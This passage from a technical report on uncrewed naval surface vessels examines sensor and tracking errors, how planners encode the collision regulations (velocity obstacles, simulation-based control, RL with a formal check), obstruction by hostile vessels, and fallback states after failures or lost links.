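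High scores can also depend on computing time that a ship does not have. The winner of a separate contest on thermal images combined six models and needed two to three minutes per image on a powerful processor. A ship at 20 knots covers up to a nautical mile in that time. In the contest for small onboard computers, entries had to process at least 30 images per second. The winner found 69.7 per cent of the obstacles, and 62.6 per cent of its detections were correct, but it did not beat the previous year's winner. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) listed tiny and visually ambiguous objects as open problems, and small objects remained the main difficulty a year later.

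These error rates apply to single images, and a ship gets many images of the same boat. Misses tend to cluster, because a boat that is too small or hidden by glare in one image will probably be so in the next. The chance of missing a boat in five consecutive images is therefore usually higher than the roughly 1 in 400 that a 30 per cent miss rate would give if misses were independent.

### Joining detections into tracks

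At each update, the tracker has to decide which new detection belongs to which known vessel. NavEYE does this for AIS reports and radar contacts by comparing latitude, longitude, speed and course. It calculates a distance between each report and each contact,

D = √(ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ),

where Δ lists the four differences and S holds the expected squared error of each. In effect, the program divides each difference by its usual error, so that a difference of a few knots can be compared with one of a few hundred metres. It rejects any pair with D above 3 and then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. At the settings in the trial, two reports nearly a nautical mile apart could still count as one ship if their speeds and courses agreed.

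The NavEYE team tested this on 135 minutes of recordings from open water, narrow channels and ports near Zhoushan. In open water, 84.6 per cent of the program's AIS–radar matches were correct, and it found 83.4 per cent of the true matches. In ports and anchorages, 82 per cent of its matches were correct, but it found only 74.6 per cent of the true ones. An older method, multiple hypothesis tracking, was correct in only 31.9 per cent of its matches in port. The program successfully linked these tracks to ships in the camera image in 83.1 per cent of cases when it used both bearing and distance, and in 32.3 per cent when it used bearing alone.

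An uncrewed ship might do worse than the trial suggests. The radar's plotting aid was in manual mode, in which a person normally picks out the echoes to follow, so the trial largely avoided the clutter problem. The team also used different camera-matching settings for each type of water.

A wrong match does more harm than a wrong label on the display, because a tracker that joins one ship's earlier positions to another ship's later ones calculates a velocity that neither ship has.

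### Misjudging a contact's motion

A tracker estimates velocity from successive positions. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts the contact's position at the next update, then combines the prediction with the new measurement, weighting each by its reliability. The Trondheim trackers modelled vessels as moving at a nearly constant velocity. This smooths out measurement noise, but the estimate lags when a contact turns.

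From the estimated motion, the software calculates the closest point of approach. Let **r** be the contact's position minus the ship's own position, and **v** the contact's velocity minus the ship's own velocity. Then

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

Here **r**·**v** is the dot product, which is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. A negative TCPA means the vessels have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, the distance between them stays the same and the first formula does not apply.

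Suppose a ship steers north at 20 knots, and a contact 4 nautical miles away on bearing 045° (north-east) steers west, also at 20 knots. With the eastward component first, **r** = (2.83, 2.83) nautical miles and **v** = (−20, 0) − (0, 20) = (−20, −20) knots. So **r**·**v** is about −113 and |**v**|² is 800, which gives a TCPA of 0.141 hours, or about 8.5 minutes. The relative motion cancels **r** exactly in that time, so CPA is zero and the ships will collide if neither changes course or speed.

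Now suppose that the software wrongly estimates the contact's speed as 16 knots. The relative velocity becomes (−16, −20), TCPA rises to 9.3 minutes, and the software predicts that the contact will pass astern with a CPA of about 0.44 nautical miles (820 metres). A ship that reacts to any CPA under half a mile would still manoeuvre, but one with a quarter-mile limit for a crowded strait would hold its course towards a collision.

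Further measurements should reveal the error, but slowly. On a true collision course, the contact would stay on bearing 045°. At 16 knots, its bearing would change by about three-quarters of a degree after one minute, which is around the limit of what an X-band radar can resolve. After three minutes the difference would be about 3 degrees and much easier to detect, but more than a third of the available time would have passed.

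Errors of a similar size occur in practice. The NavEYE team compared its estimates of a 62-metre ferry's speed and course with data from a satellite positioning logger on board. Radar alone gave average errors of 1.73 in speed, presumably in knots, and 11.6 degrees in course. Adding AIS reduced these to 0.64 and 9.9 degrees. In the example above, a 10-degree course error in either direction, with the speed correct, would give a predicted miss distance of about 0.35 miles. The NavEYE measurements come from one ferry on a regular route, and a small boat that changes course often would probably be harder to track.

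A vessel's estimated position can also jump when a data source drops out. When the NavEYE team simulated a loss of AIS, switching straight to radar moved the ferry's apparent position by 210 metres. Gradually blending the old prediction with the new data cut the jump to 23 metres. Without this kind of smoothing, the software could mistake the jump for a manoeuvre.

A single CPA figure does not show this uncertainty. In their review of ship sensors, Liu and colleagues argue that programs should carry the uncertainty from perception and prediction through to the choice of manoeuvre. In the example, the software would then report that the contact might pass half a mile away or might hit the ship, and the planner could act on the worse possibility.

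### Misclassifying a contact

Under the COLREGs, a motor vessel normally keeps clear of a vessel that is sailing, fishing or unable to manoeuvre freely. The software therefore has to determine what the other vessel is doing as well as what it looks like. A trawler heading home with its gear stowed counts as an ordinary motor vessel, as does a yacht motoring with its sails up. Vessels show particular lights at night and black shapes by day to indicate these conditions. AIS messages can also include this information, but only if the crew has entered the right status.

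The recent image sets are a poor test of identifying a vessel's type. WUTDet labels every vessel "ship". Liang and colleagues argue that detailed categories are not critical for deciding how to avoid a collision, and that the smallest ships show too little detail to classify reliably. They are right about the smallest ships, and any ship has to be avoided, whatever its type. But the type helps to decide which ship should give way, and a program that has only learned "ship" cannot identify the type from the image.

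The image set for another MaCVi contest has eight classes of moving obstacle, including swimmers, rowing boats and paddle boards, but it puts boats and ships in one class. Even with these broad classes, Kiefer and colleagues report that the best entry scored only 37.7 out of 100 for finding and outlining moving obstacles, compared with 95.8 for water, sky and fixed obstacles. An average over the whole image would therefore greatly overstate the program's performance on the objects that matter most for collisions.

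The Overlord draft had a related gap. It required the ship to follow Rules 11 to 19 of the COLREGs, which include the rule on fishing and sailing vessels, but deferred the rules on the lights and shapes that identify these vessels. Software can follow Rules 11 to 19 in a test where the organisers tell it what each contact is, but fail to follow them at sea, where it has to identify contacts itself.

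### Radio silence and false data

Under emission control, a warship has to build its contact picture without radar, its best sensor. It can still receive other ships' AIS broadcasts, but it loses its only direct measurement of range to distant vessels. The MASC solicitation, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, calls for a vessel that can avoid others without radio emissions and automatically adjust its emissions to its mission orders.

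Cameras measure range poorly. NavEYE's software estimates a ship's distance from how low its waterline appears in the picture. The camera stood 12.5 metres up, and from that height the waterlines of ships two and four miles away are only two or three pixels apart. A slight error in measuring the pitch of the camera's own ship would make the two distances indistinguishable. Speed estimates depend on range, so CPA and TCPA also become unreliable. The bearing remains good, so the software can still recognise the steady bearing of a collision course, but it may not be able to determine whether the collision is three minutes away or ten. In fog, a small boat without AIS might not be visible to the camera until it is very close.

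When data are false or jammed, the picture may look complete but be wrong. Liu and colleagues list switched-off transmitters and false signals among the weaknesses of AIS. A false report can show a ship where there is none or put a real ship in the wrong place. Loss of satellite positioning also affects AIS, because ships generally broadcast positions from their satellite receivers.

The CPA formulas use only relative position, which radar measures without satellites. If the ship's own position is wrong by half a mile, its radar contacts stay in the right place relative to it, but its AIS contacts all shift by the same half mile. A consistent gap between the two sets is therefore a useful warning that the ship's position is wrong. A false position also makes charted rocks and shallows appear in the wrong place, and radar tracks of other ships cannot correct this.

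Cameras offer a partial check on position. In a MaCVi contest on matching buoys in an image to buoys on a chart, the winner found 69 per cent of the visible buoys, and 92 per cent of its detections were correct. However, the entrants used each buoy's charted distance and bearing, which a ship would miscalculate if its own position were badly wrong. Software can also estimate a ship's movement from video alone. *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading program drifted by an average of 9.15 per cent over 20 test clips, compared with 28 per cent for assuming a constant velocity. If that is a share of the distance travelled, the leading program would be off by about 0.9 miles after ten miles. The scoring also rescaled each estimated track to fit the true one, a correction not available at sea.

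Comparing sensors can reveal false data only if the sensors normally agree. In the NavEYE trial, about one AIS–radar match in six was wrong with no sign of interference, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of deception. When an AIS report and a radar echo disagree, a cautious system keeps both as possible contacts until further measurements rule one out. The ship may then manoeuvre to avoid a vessel that does not exist, which wastes time and could confuse real ships nearby, but it is less likely to hit a real vessel that its software had discarded.

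## Contact avoidance under the collision regulations

Once the software has mapped the contacts around the ship, a planning program has to choose a course and speed that keep clear of them and comply with the COLREGs. The rule numbers and wording below follow the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

### What the steering rules require

Rules 5 to 8 apply in any visibility. Rules 11 to 18 apply only between vessels "in sight of one another", which excludes vessels that have detected each other by radar alone. Rule 19 covers vessels that cannot see each other in or near fog, heavy rain and similar conditions.

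| Rule | What a ship must do | What the programmer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5, lookout | Watch and listen at all times, using all available means | Which sensors are enough in which conditions |
| 6, safe speed | Go slowly enough to avoid a collision and to stop in a suitable distance | A speed for each mix of visibility, traffic, sea state and stopping distance |
| 7, risk of collision | Assume a risk if in doubt, or if an approaching vessel's compass bearing hardly changes | How much change in bearing is enough |
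| 8, avoiding action | Act in ample time, with a change that others can readily see | A time and a size of turn |
| 13, overtaking | Keep clear of a vessel when coming up from more than 22.5° behind its beam (the line straight out from its side) | Which side to pass on |
| 14, head-on | Both vessels turn to starboard (right) | How nearly opposite the courses must be |
| 15, crossing | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead | Where "crossing" begins and "head-on" ends |
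| 16, give-way vessel | Take early and substantial action | A time and a distance |
| 17, stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed at first; later it may act, and finally it must | The moment at which each stage begins |
| 18, vessel types | A motor vessel keeps clear of vessels that are sailing, fishing or unable to manoeuvre freely | A way to recognise them |
| 19, restricted visibility | Every vessel goes at a safe speed and acts to avoid a close approach | When to switch to this rule |

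The duty to keep clear while overtaking overrides Rule 18, so a sailing boat that overtakes a motor vessel has to keep clear of it. The duty lasts until the overtaking vessel is past and clear, however much the bearing changes. Software therefore has to record how an encounter began, because the latest positions alone may look like a crossing.

Under Rule 18, a USV sailing with a carrier normally has to keep out of the way of a vessel that is launching or recovering aircraft or transferring supplies under way, because such a vessel counts as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. This applies even where the USV would have been the stand-on vessel in an ordinary crossing.

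In fog there is no stand-on vessel. A ship that detects another by radar alone must work out whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, act in ample time. It should avoid turning to port (left) for a vessel ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. If it hears a fog signal from ahead, it must slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, unless it has established that there is no risk. A planner needs a separate set of responses for fog and a test for when to use them. A later section covers the legal question of whether a camera image puts two vessels "in sight" of each other.

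### Turning words into numbers

Rule 2 holds owners and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen". Rule 8 calls for action in "ample time". The regulations don't quantify either phrase, but a program needs numbers to apply them.

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) rewrites the encounter rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and by when. Its program checks for a collision course up to seven minutes ahead. If an encounter persists for 60 seconds, the give-way vessel must start a suitable turn within 130 seconds and be off the collision course within 200 seconds. A turn counts as readily visible if it is at least 20°. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which trains software on encounters designed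 to make it break the rules, uses a similar formula.

These numbers are reasonable for a container ship on the open sea, but none of them comes from the COLREGs. In a narrow strait, a ship that reacted to every possible collision seven minutes away might manoeuvre constantly.

Programmers also disagree about which angles of approach count as head-on. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which describes a program for monitoring rule compliance in real time, counts a contact as head-on if it approaches from within 10° of the bow on either side. Krasowski and Althoff use 5°. The difference hardly matters for a contact 7° to starboard, because the ship has to turn to starboard either way. If the contact is 7° to port, the ship would turn to starboard under the 10° limit but hold its course as the stand-on vessel under the 5° limit. Rule 14 supports the wider limit, since it requires a ship in doubt to assume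 that the encounter is head-on.

Rule 17 is harder to reduce to a threshold. A stand-on vessel may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. That second moment depends on how quickly the give-way vessel can turn and stop, which the software can only estimate.

Some researchers quantify the vagueness in the rules without removing it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method based on fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. The method combines distance, speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a confidence level. A supervisor can interpret this advice more easily than a bare threshold, but someone still has to choose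 the scales. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues listed interpreting the COLREGs and encoding them in algorithms among the continuing challenges.

### Velocity obstacles

In the earlier example, the ship is steering north at 20 knots, and a contact 4 nautical miles away on bearing 045° is steering west at the same speed. They will collide in about 8.5 minutes. The contact is on the ship's starboard side, so Rule 15 makes the ship the give-way vessel.

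One way to find a safe course is to work out which velocities would lead to a collision. The planner enlarges the contact by the size of its own ship, so that it can treat its own ship as a point. The velocity obstacle is then

VO = {**v**ₐ : the line **p**ₐ + *t*(**v**ₐ − **v**ᵦ), for *t* ≥ 0, meets the enlarged contact},

where **p**ₐ and **v**ₐ are the ship's position and velocity and **v**ᵦ is the contact's velocity. On a graph of possible velocities this set is a cone. Any velocity outside it is safe, provided that the contact holds its course and speed.

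Suppose the planner in the example enlarges the contact to a circle with a radius of one mile. If the ship keeps its speed and turns by an angle θ, its closest distance to the contact is 4 sin(θ/2) miles. A 10° turn gives 0.35 miles, 20° gives 0.69 and 30° gives 1.04, so any turn of less than about 29° falls inside the cone. The distances are the same for turns to port and starboard, but a turn to port would take the ship across the contact's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15.

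Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues (2011), in *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*, built the rules into this graph. They divided the velocities outside the cone according to whether the ship would pass with the contact on its right, pass with it on its left, or move away from it. When the ship is overtaking, meeting a vessel head-on or giving way to one from the right, the planner forbids passing with the contact on the right. It then scores each remaining velocity by

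J = w₁/τ + w₂‖**v**_ref − **v**ₐ‖,

where τ is the time to collision, **v**_ref is the velocity that leads to the next waypoint, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The lowest score wins. The program compared 4,096 combinations of speed and direction in about a millisecond, and chose afresh every second.

Noisy tracks could make such a planner switch a rule on and off from one second to the next. Kuwata and colleagues therefore kept a rule in force until the contact had failed to meet the rule's conditions several times in a row. This also makes the ship's intentions clearer to people on other boats, because the ship completes a manoeuvre once it has begun.

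In tests on the water at 5 to 12 knots, the planner handled crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters with an 11-metre boat driven by a person. In one run, the boat came from the left and did not give way, and the USV made an emergency manoeuvre when the two came close. A 2014 journal article by Kuwata and colleagues reports experiments with up to four vessels, which they believed to be the first such demonstration at sea without communication between the vessels. These runs show that the method works on a real boat with real sensors, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate.

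The guarantee depends on constant velocities and accurate tracks. In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) allow for inaccurate tracks by widening the cone to cover the largest expected errors in the contact's position and velocity. They also cover shallow areas with circles, which they treat as stationary obstacles. Their planner replaces each cone with a straight boundary on the side that the rules permit, then finds the allowed velocity closest to the desired one. They tested it in simulation on the Imazu scenarios, a standard set of encounters.

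A planner that always picks the closest allowed velocity will tend to choose manoeuvres that keep the required distance but are hard for other crews to recognise. In the example, with the same one-mile circle, that velocity is 14.4 knots on a course of 014.5°. The ship would pass exactly one mile away, but the 14.5° turn is below Krasowski and Althoff's 20° threshold and may be hard for the other crew to notice. Rule 8 requires a change that is readily apparent, so the planner also needs a minimum size of turn.

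If no allowed velocity exists, Patil and colleagues' planner stops the ship. Stopping can be unsafe because a contact may be heading for the place where the ship stops. The straight boundaries also rule out some velocities that the cones would allow, so the planner may stop a ship that could have kept moving safely. A heavy ship takes time to reach any new velocity and may remain on a collision course in the meantime.

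### Simulating candidate manoeuvres

Predictive control deals with the ship's slow response by simulating it. In *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016) give the planner 13 course changes, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, and four engine orders: normal speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. The planner simulates the ship's path for each of the 52 combinations, including the effects of wind and current, and assumes that contacts continue in straight lines. It chooses the combination with the lowest hazard and repeats the process every five seconds.

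The collision risk from a contact at a predicted distance *d* and future time *t* is

R = (1/|t − t₀|ᵖ)(d_safe/d)^q if d ≤ d_safe, and 0 otherwise,

where t₀ is the present. With the typical values p = 1 and q = 4, halving the distance multiplies the risk by 16, and a danger two minutes away counts half as much as one a minute away. The planner multiplies R by a cost C, which grows with the square of the relative speed, as the energy of a collision does. The hazard of each option is then

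H = max(C·R + κμ) + f + g.

The maximum is over all contacts and all times in the simulation. The indicator μ is 1 if the option would break the head-on or crossing rule and 0 otherwise, and κ is the penalty for breaking it. The term f penalises leaving the planned course and speed or changing the previous decision, and g penalises approaching charted shallows.

In the crossing example, with a safe distance of one mile, a 15° turn leaves a large collision term because the ships would pass only half a mile apart. A 30° turn appears to be just enough if the ship responds immediately, but if it takes the equivalent of a minute to respond, the gap shrinks to about 3.5 miles before the turn takes effect, and the ships would pass only 0.91 miles apart. The next option, 45°, gives 1.35 miles. With settings that favour turning over slowing down, the planner would choose 45° to starboard, because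 the same turn to port would break the crossing rule.

Johansen and colleagues' planner is guaranteed to find the best of its 52 options after a fixed number of simulations, but that option may still be unsafe. Because breaking a rule only adds a penalty, the planner can break one when every lawful option scores worse. This flexibility is valuable in an emergency, but the relative sizes of κ, C and the other settings then determine when the ship breaks the rules. Johansen and colleagues note that these settings involve economic, ethical and legal considerations beyond the COLREGs.

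All of the tests were simulations. In one, several vessels crossed from port without giving way, and the planner steered the ship between them. Johansen and colleagues then added cases in which each contact's speed was wrong by 1 metre per second or its direction by 3°, and the planner stopped the ship to let the others pass. Stopping lost time, but the ship's safety no longer depended on precise predictions.

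Newer planners also predict how other vessels will respond. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or rule violation. In the head-on encounter it describes in detail, each vessel planned to make half of the avoiding movement and predicted that the other would make the rest. With only twenty encounters, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95 per cent confidence. The results also give little evidence of what happens when the other vessel does not make its half of the movement.

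### Learned steering with a formal check

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to choose those that earn a higher score. A designer can lower the score for collisions and rule violations, but the program may still incur some of these penalties to reach its destination sooner. Krasowski and Althoff therefore added a separate check that removes unlawful actions before the program chooses one.

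The check first determines which rule applies. If the ship is the stand-on vessel, it may only hold course and speed. If it must give way, the check searches through sequences of turns and accelerations. A sequence passes if it begins with a turn of at least 20° in the correct direction, keeps the vessels apart throughout and ends with the ship off the collision course. The search assumes that the other vessel holds its course and speed.

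A second prediction covers vessels that ignore the rules. The program calculates every position the other vessel could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If this area overlaps the ship's own path, an emergency controller takes over.

Krasowski and Althoff trained ten copies of each program and tested them on 600 artificial encounters:

| Program | Reached its destination | Collided | Rule violations per run |
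|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no score for the encounter rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Learned, with a score for the encounter rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| The same program, with the check added after training | 47.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Learned with the check in place | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |

Scoring compliance with the rules had little effect on the number of collisions, whereas the check eliminated them. The check slightly reduced the number of completed voyages if it was present during training, and reduced it very sharply if it was added later. This is probably because a program trained without the check had learned little about the situations the check then forced it into. In 49 encounters based on recorded traffic off the US coast, the program trained with the check also had no collisions and reached its destination 78.2 per cent of the time.

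The proof covers the coded rules for ordinary encounters and holds regardless of what the program has learned. It does not cover the emergency controller, because the COLREGs do not define what minimising the risk of collision means. The absence of collisions has therefore been shown in tests but not proved. The proof also assumes two motor vessels on the open sea, no fixed obstacles and perfect knowledge of the other vessel's position and motion. The tracking errors described in the previous section would violate the last assumption on most voyages.

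In the artificial tests, the other vessel kept to a nearly straight path even when it should have given way, so the tests exercised the emergency controller. They did not include a vessel that turned the wrong way at the last moment.

### Adding a third vessel

A variation on the crossing encounter adds a faster vessel that is overtaking the ship. This vessel is half a mile behind the ship and half a mile to starboard, steering north at 25 knots. If nobody changes course, it will pass half a mile off the ship's starboard side.

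Rule 15 now requires the ship to keep clear of the crossing vessel, normally by turning to starboard, while Rule 17 requires it to hold its course and speed for the overtaking vessel. A 30° turn to starboard would clear the crossing vessel by one mile, but it would bring the ship within about 170 metres of the overtaking vessel roughly three minutes later.

The ship could instead slow to 10 knots on its present course. Ignoring the time it takes to slow down, it would pass the crossing vessel at 1.26 miles, and the overtaking vessel would still pass half a mile away, only sooner. This breaks the duty to maintain speed but leaves more room than the turn. The overtaking vessel would pass only a quarter of a mile from the crossing vessel, so it may turn to starboard. If it does so early, the ship would have room to turn to starboard too, but the ship cannot predict whether or when the overtaking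 vessel will turn.

Johansen and colleagues simulated a similar conflict. Their basic planner changed course several times and followed what they called a "very unpredictable path". When they added predictions in which the other vessels also turned to starboard, the planner slowed the ship for a time and then turned once.

The COLREGs do not specify which duty takes priority in such a case. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes the choice explicit. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority. Giving way and standing on both rank below it, but neither ranks above the other because the law sets no order between them. The program takes a list of possible paths for each vessel and looks for combinations in which no vessel could better meet these priorities by changing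 only its own path. It then chooses the one with the best total score for safety and compliance.

They applied the method to seven simulated encounters of two to four vessels. No vessels collided. The vessels broke no rules in the two encounters between two vessels, but broke at least one in every encounter with three or four. In one, each of three vessels had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other, and all three turned to starboard. In the encounter with an overtaking and a crossing vessel, as in the example above, the vessels met every duty to give way but broke two duties to stand on. One four-vessel encounter produced five violations, including a failure to give way to a fishing vessel.

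For each violation, Lercher and colleagues could show that any path that fixed it would have worsened something of higher or unranked priority. This gives an investigator a reason for each broken rule, which is harder to extract from a single weighted score. The method is much less practical for steering, because the vessels commit to complete paths before the encounter begins and must exchange proposed paths by radio unless they know one another's preferences. A fishing boat is unlikely to have the equipment, and a USV under emission control cannot transmit.

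A USV test programme could easily miss such conflicts. The *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan* lists separate tests for navigating among many contacts and for complying with the COLREGs. Unless the compliance test also includes several vessels at once, a planner could pass both tests without having to choose between two conflicting duties.

### Obeying the rules and avoiding collisions

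The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 collisions, which found that violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. This is a good reason to build the rules into a planner. But the analysis does not measure how much risk a compliant planner would remove, because a study of collisions alone cannot show how often ships break the rules without harm.

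A ship can also follow the rules and still be hit. Suppose a motorboat that should give way to a USV needs ten seconds to swerve clear, while the USV needs a minute to get out of the boat's path. The USV's duty to act begins only when the boat can no longer avoid the collision alone, about ten seconds before impact, when the USV can do very little. Rule 17 permits the USV to act earlier, and a safe planner has to do so. Its programmer must therefore code what the rules permit as well as what they require or forbid.

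Two vessels may also interpret the same rules differently. In one of Kuwata and colleagues' tests, the USV met a boat head-on but turned to port, because its waypoint lay that way and the boat was still far enough away. Johansen and colleagues' planner also turned to port in a head-on encounter, at a distance where its settings did not yet apply the COLREGs. If the officer on the other ship already sees a risk of collision and turns to starboard, both ships will move towards the same side, though each could claim to have followed the rules. A planner should therefore avoid turning to port for an approaching ship even somewhat beyond the distance at which it starts applying the rules.

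In the opposite case, a ship breaks a rule to stay safe, and the rules themselves give this some support. Rule 2 allows a departure when it is necessary to avoid immediate danger, and Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. Slowing down in the three-vessel example is sensible, although a lawyer could dispute whether a danger several minutes away is "immediate". A planner that treats every rule as absolute would have no lawful option there, while one that assigns only a small penalty to breaking a rule might do so just to save fuel. A planner can avoid both faults by ranking collision avoidance first, the encounter rules second, and speed and convenience third.

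### Vessels that exploit a ship that yields

Warships also meet vessels that want to obstruct them. If a USV always gives way, a hostile captain can repeatedly approach from its starboard side and make it turn. Several boats together could leave the planner with no velocity it considers safe, and Patil and colleagues' program would then stop the ship. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, a vessel's random changes of course and speed put it on course to intercept the ship, which slowed and eventually stopped. An opponent could make the same changes deliberately.

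A formal check can also create a weakness that an opponent could exploit. Krasowski and Althoff's program leaves its emergency mode only when the other vessel is behind the ship and heading away from it. A boat that followed the USV on the same course would not meet this condition, so it could in principle keep the USV in emergency mode. Krasowski and Althoff designed the program for merchant traffic, where few vessels would behave like this. A naval version would need a different condition for leaving emergency mode.

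Careless crews cause the same difficulty unintentionally. *Proactive Collision Avoidance for ASVs using A Dynamic Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles Method* (Kufoalor, Brekke and Johansen, 2018) proposes a planner that assesses whether each contact is cooperating and adapts its own manoeuvres accordingly. The planner is also meant to encourage other vessels to follow the COLREGs. This should help when a watch officer is willing to give way but slow to react. However, an opponent could cooperate until the last minute, leading the planner to wrongly predict further cooperation.

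The USV could also hold its course instead of yielding and leave the other vessel to turn away. Let *q* be the probability that the other vessel does so, *D* the cost of the delay if the USV yields, and *L* the loss from a collision. Holding course is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*L* < *D*. With a $40 million ship and a delay that costs $10,000, the other vessel would have to turn away more than 99.97 per cent of the time, even if the calculation ignores the people aboard that vessel. The software can rarely be almost certain of the other captain's intentions from a course, a speed and a camera image.

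However, *D* may be much more than one short delay. If yielding encourages an opponent to obstruct every USV on every voyage, the harm to the navy grows with each obstruction, and in wartime a delay could cause a mission to fail. This is a reason to make such obstruction harder, but not to program a ship to risk a collision in peacetime. The USV can turn early, while it still has room to choose a route towards its destination. It can sound warning signals, and it can alert a human supervisor when the same vessel has forced it to manoeuvre several times. None of the planners described here includes a tested method for recognising that pattern.

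Recording who broke the rules might deter some opponents. Lercher and colleagues tested whether an outside observer could identify a vessel that ignored the rules and went straight for its goal at full speed. Their method identified it in three of four cases. In the fourth, the vessel was the stand-on vessel in relation to both others, so it could lawfully hold its course while they had to give way. An opponent can obstruct a USV in the same way, without breaking any rule, by approaching from the side that makes it the stand-on vessel.

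## Safe behaviour after a failure or a lost link

These planners work only while the ship has the sensors, engines and software to carry out their decisions. When a failure means the ship cannot continue safely, it should enter a fallback state its designers chose in advance, such as stopping, holding position or returning. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines fallback states precisely, but it is a voluntary code for cargo ships that took effect in July 2026 and excludes warships.

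Under the code, a ship is in a degraded state if one of its systems has a problem but the ship can still operate within its envelope. It enters a fallback state when it cannot stay within the envelope. A ship that leaves the envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an unsafe state, which could lead directly to an accident. For example, a ship with good cameras may only be in a degraded state if it loses its radar on a clear day, but may need to enter a fallback state if the same failure happens in fog.

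A fallback state still carries risk. Engineers of automated cars call the nearest equivalent a "minimal risk condition", and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes it from a safe state because the remaining risk may exceed the accepted limit. Under IMO's code, designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and have more than one available where the assessment shows a need.

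### Why a ship cannot pull over

A car with a fault can pull over and stay there, but a ship takes much longer to stop and then drifts with the wind and current. A two-knot current carries it one nautical mile in half an hour and 16 nautical miles in an eight-hour night. It can anchor only where the water is shallow enough for its chain, and in a shipping lane an anchored ship is an obstacle.

A ship that stops still has duties to other traffic. Under the COLREGs, a drifting ship with a working engine is still under way and may have to give way. Other vessels must normally keep clear of a vessel "not under command", but that term covers only a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. Such a vessel shows two red lights by night or two black balls by day. A USV that has lost its link but can still steer itself has a weak claim to this status. Its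 software must therefore keep checking for contacts while the ship is stopped and be ready to move it.

A stopped warship with nobody aboard is also easy to board or tow away, as China's seizure of an American underwater glider in 2016 suggests. The ship's sensors and software could be worth more to an opponent than its hull.

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel were still towing them to shore until 9 o'clock the next morning. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Idling may have been the programmed response to inputs the boats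 could not use, and for a single boat it might have been a minor nuisance. But when many boats share the same software, one fault can turn them all into drifting obstacles at once.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What must still work | Where it may be reasonable | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | A way to cut the engines | Open water with little traffic | Shipping lanes, near a shore, near an enemy |
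| Hold position | Engines, steering and a position fix | A waiting area away from traffic | Narrow channels, strong currents, hostile waters |
| Continue the mission | Everything that full autonomy needs | Open ocean; waters where a stopped ship invites attack | Crowded straits; fog, if the radar has failed |
| Return | Engines, navigation and contact avoidance | Where the way back is short and quiet | Where it crosses traffic or leads an enemy to a base or parent ship |
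| Hand over to a remote operator | The link, steering, and sensors that the operator can use | Harbours and coasts with good radio coverage | Jammed or distant waters; encounters already at close range |

Stopping is the only response that works with almost everything else broken, but it leaves the ship the most exposed. The software therefore has to check what is still working before it chooses a response. Returning to the last place where the link worked makes sense if the ship has sailed out of range, but does not help if the radio is broken. If USVs always turn back when they lose their link, an enemy can also force them to retreat by jamming it.

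The right response also changes during a voyage, and under IMO's code designers should define the conditions for entering a fallback state in each phase. Suppose a USV is crossing a shipping lane two miles wide at 10 knots and loses its link halfway across. If it continues, it will be out of the lane in six minutes. If it stops and the current runs along the lane, it may stay in the traffic for hours. A sensible plan is to finish the crossing, avoiding contacts as usual, and then hold position on the far side. That plan requires working contact avoidance, so a ship whose sensors have also failed would need a different plan.

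*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes software that chooses a short manoeuvre for the interval between an alert and a human override. The software considers only paths that stay in the water and keep a minimum margin from obstacles. It chooses only once per episode, from a camera image with the candidate paths drawn on it. This could keep a ship safe while a supervisor takes over. If the link is down, nobody will take over, so the ship also needs a safe state that it can maintain for hours or days.

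### Recognising a lost link

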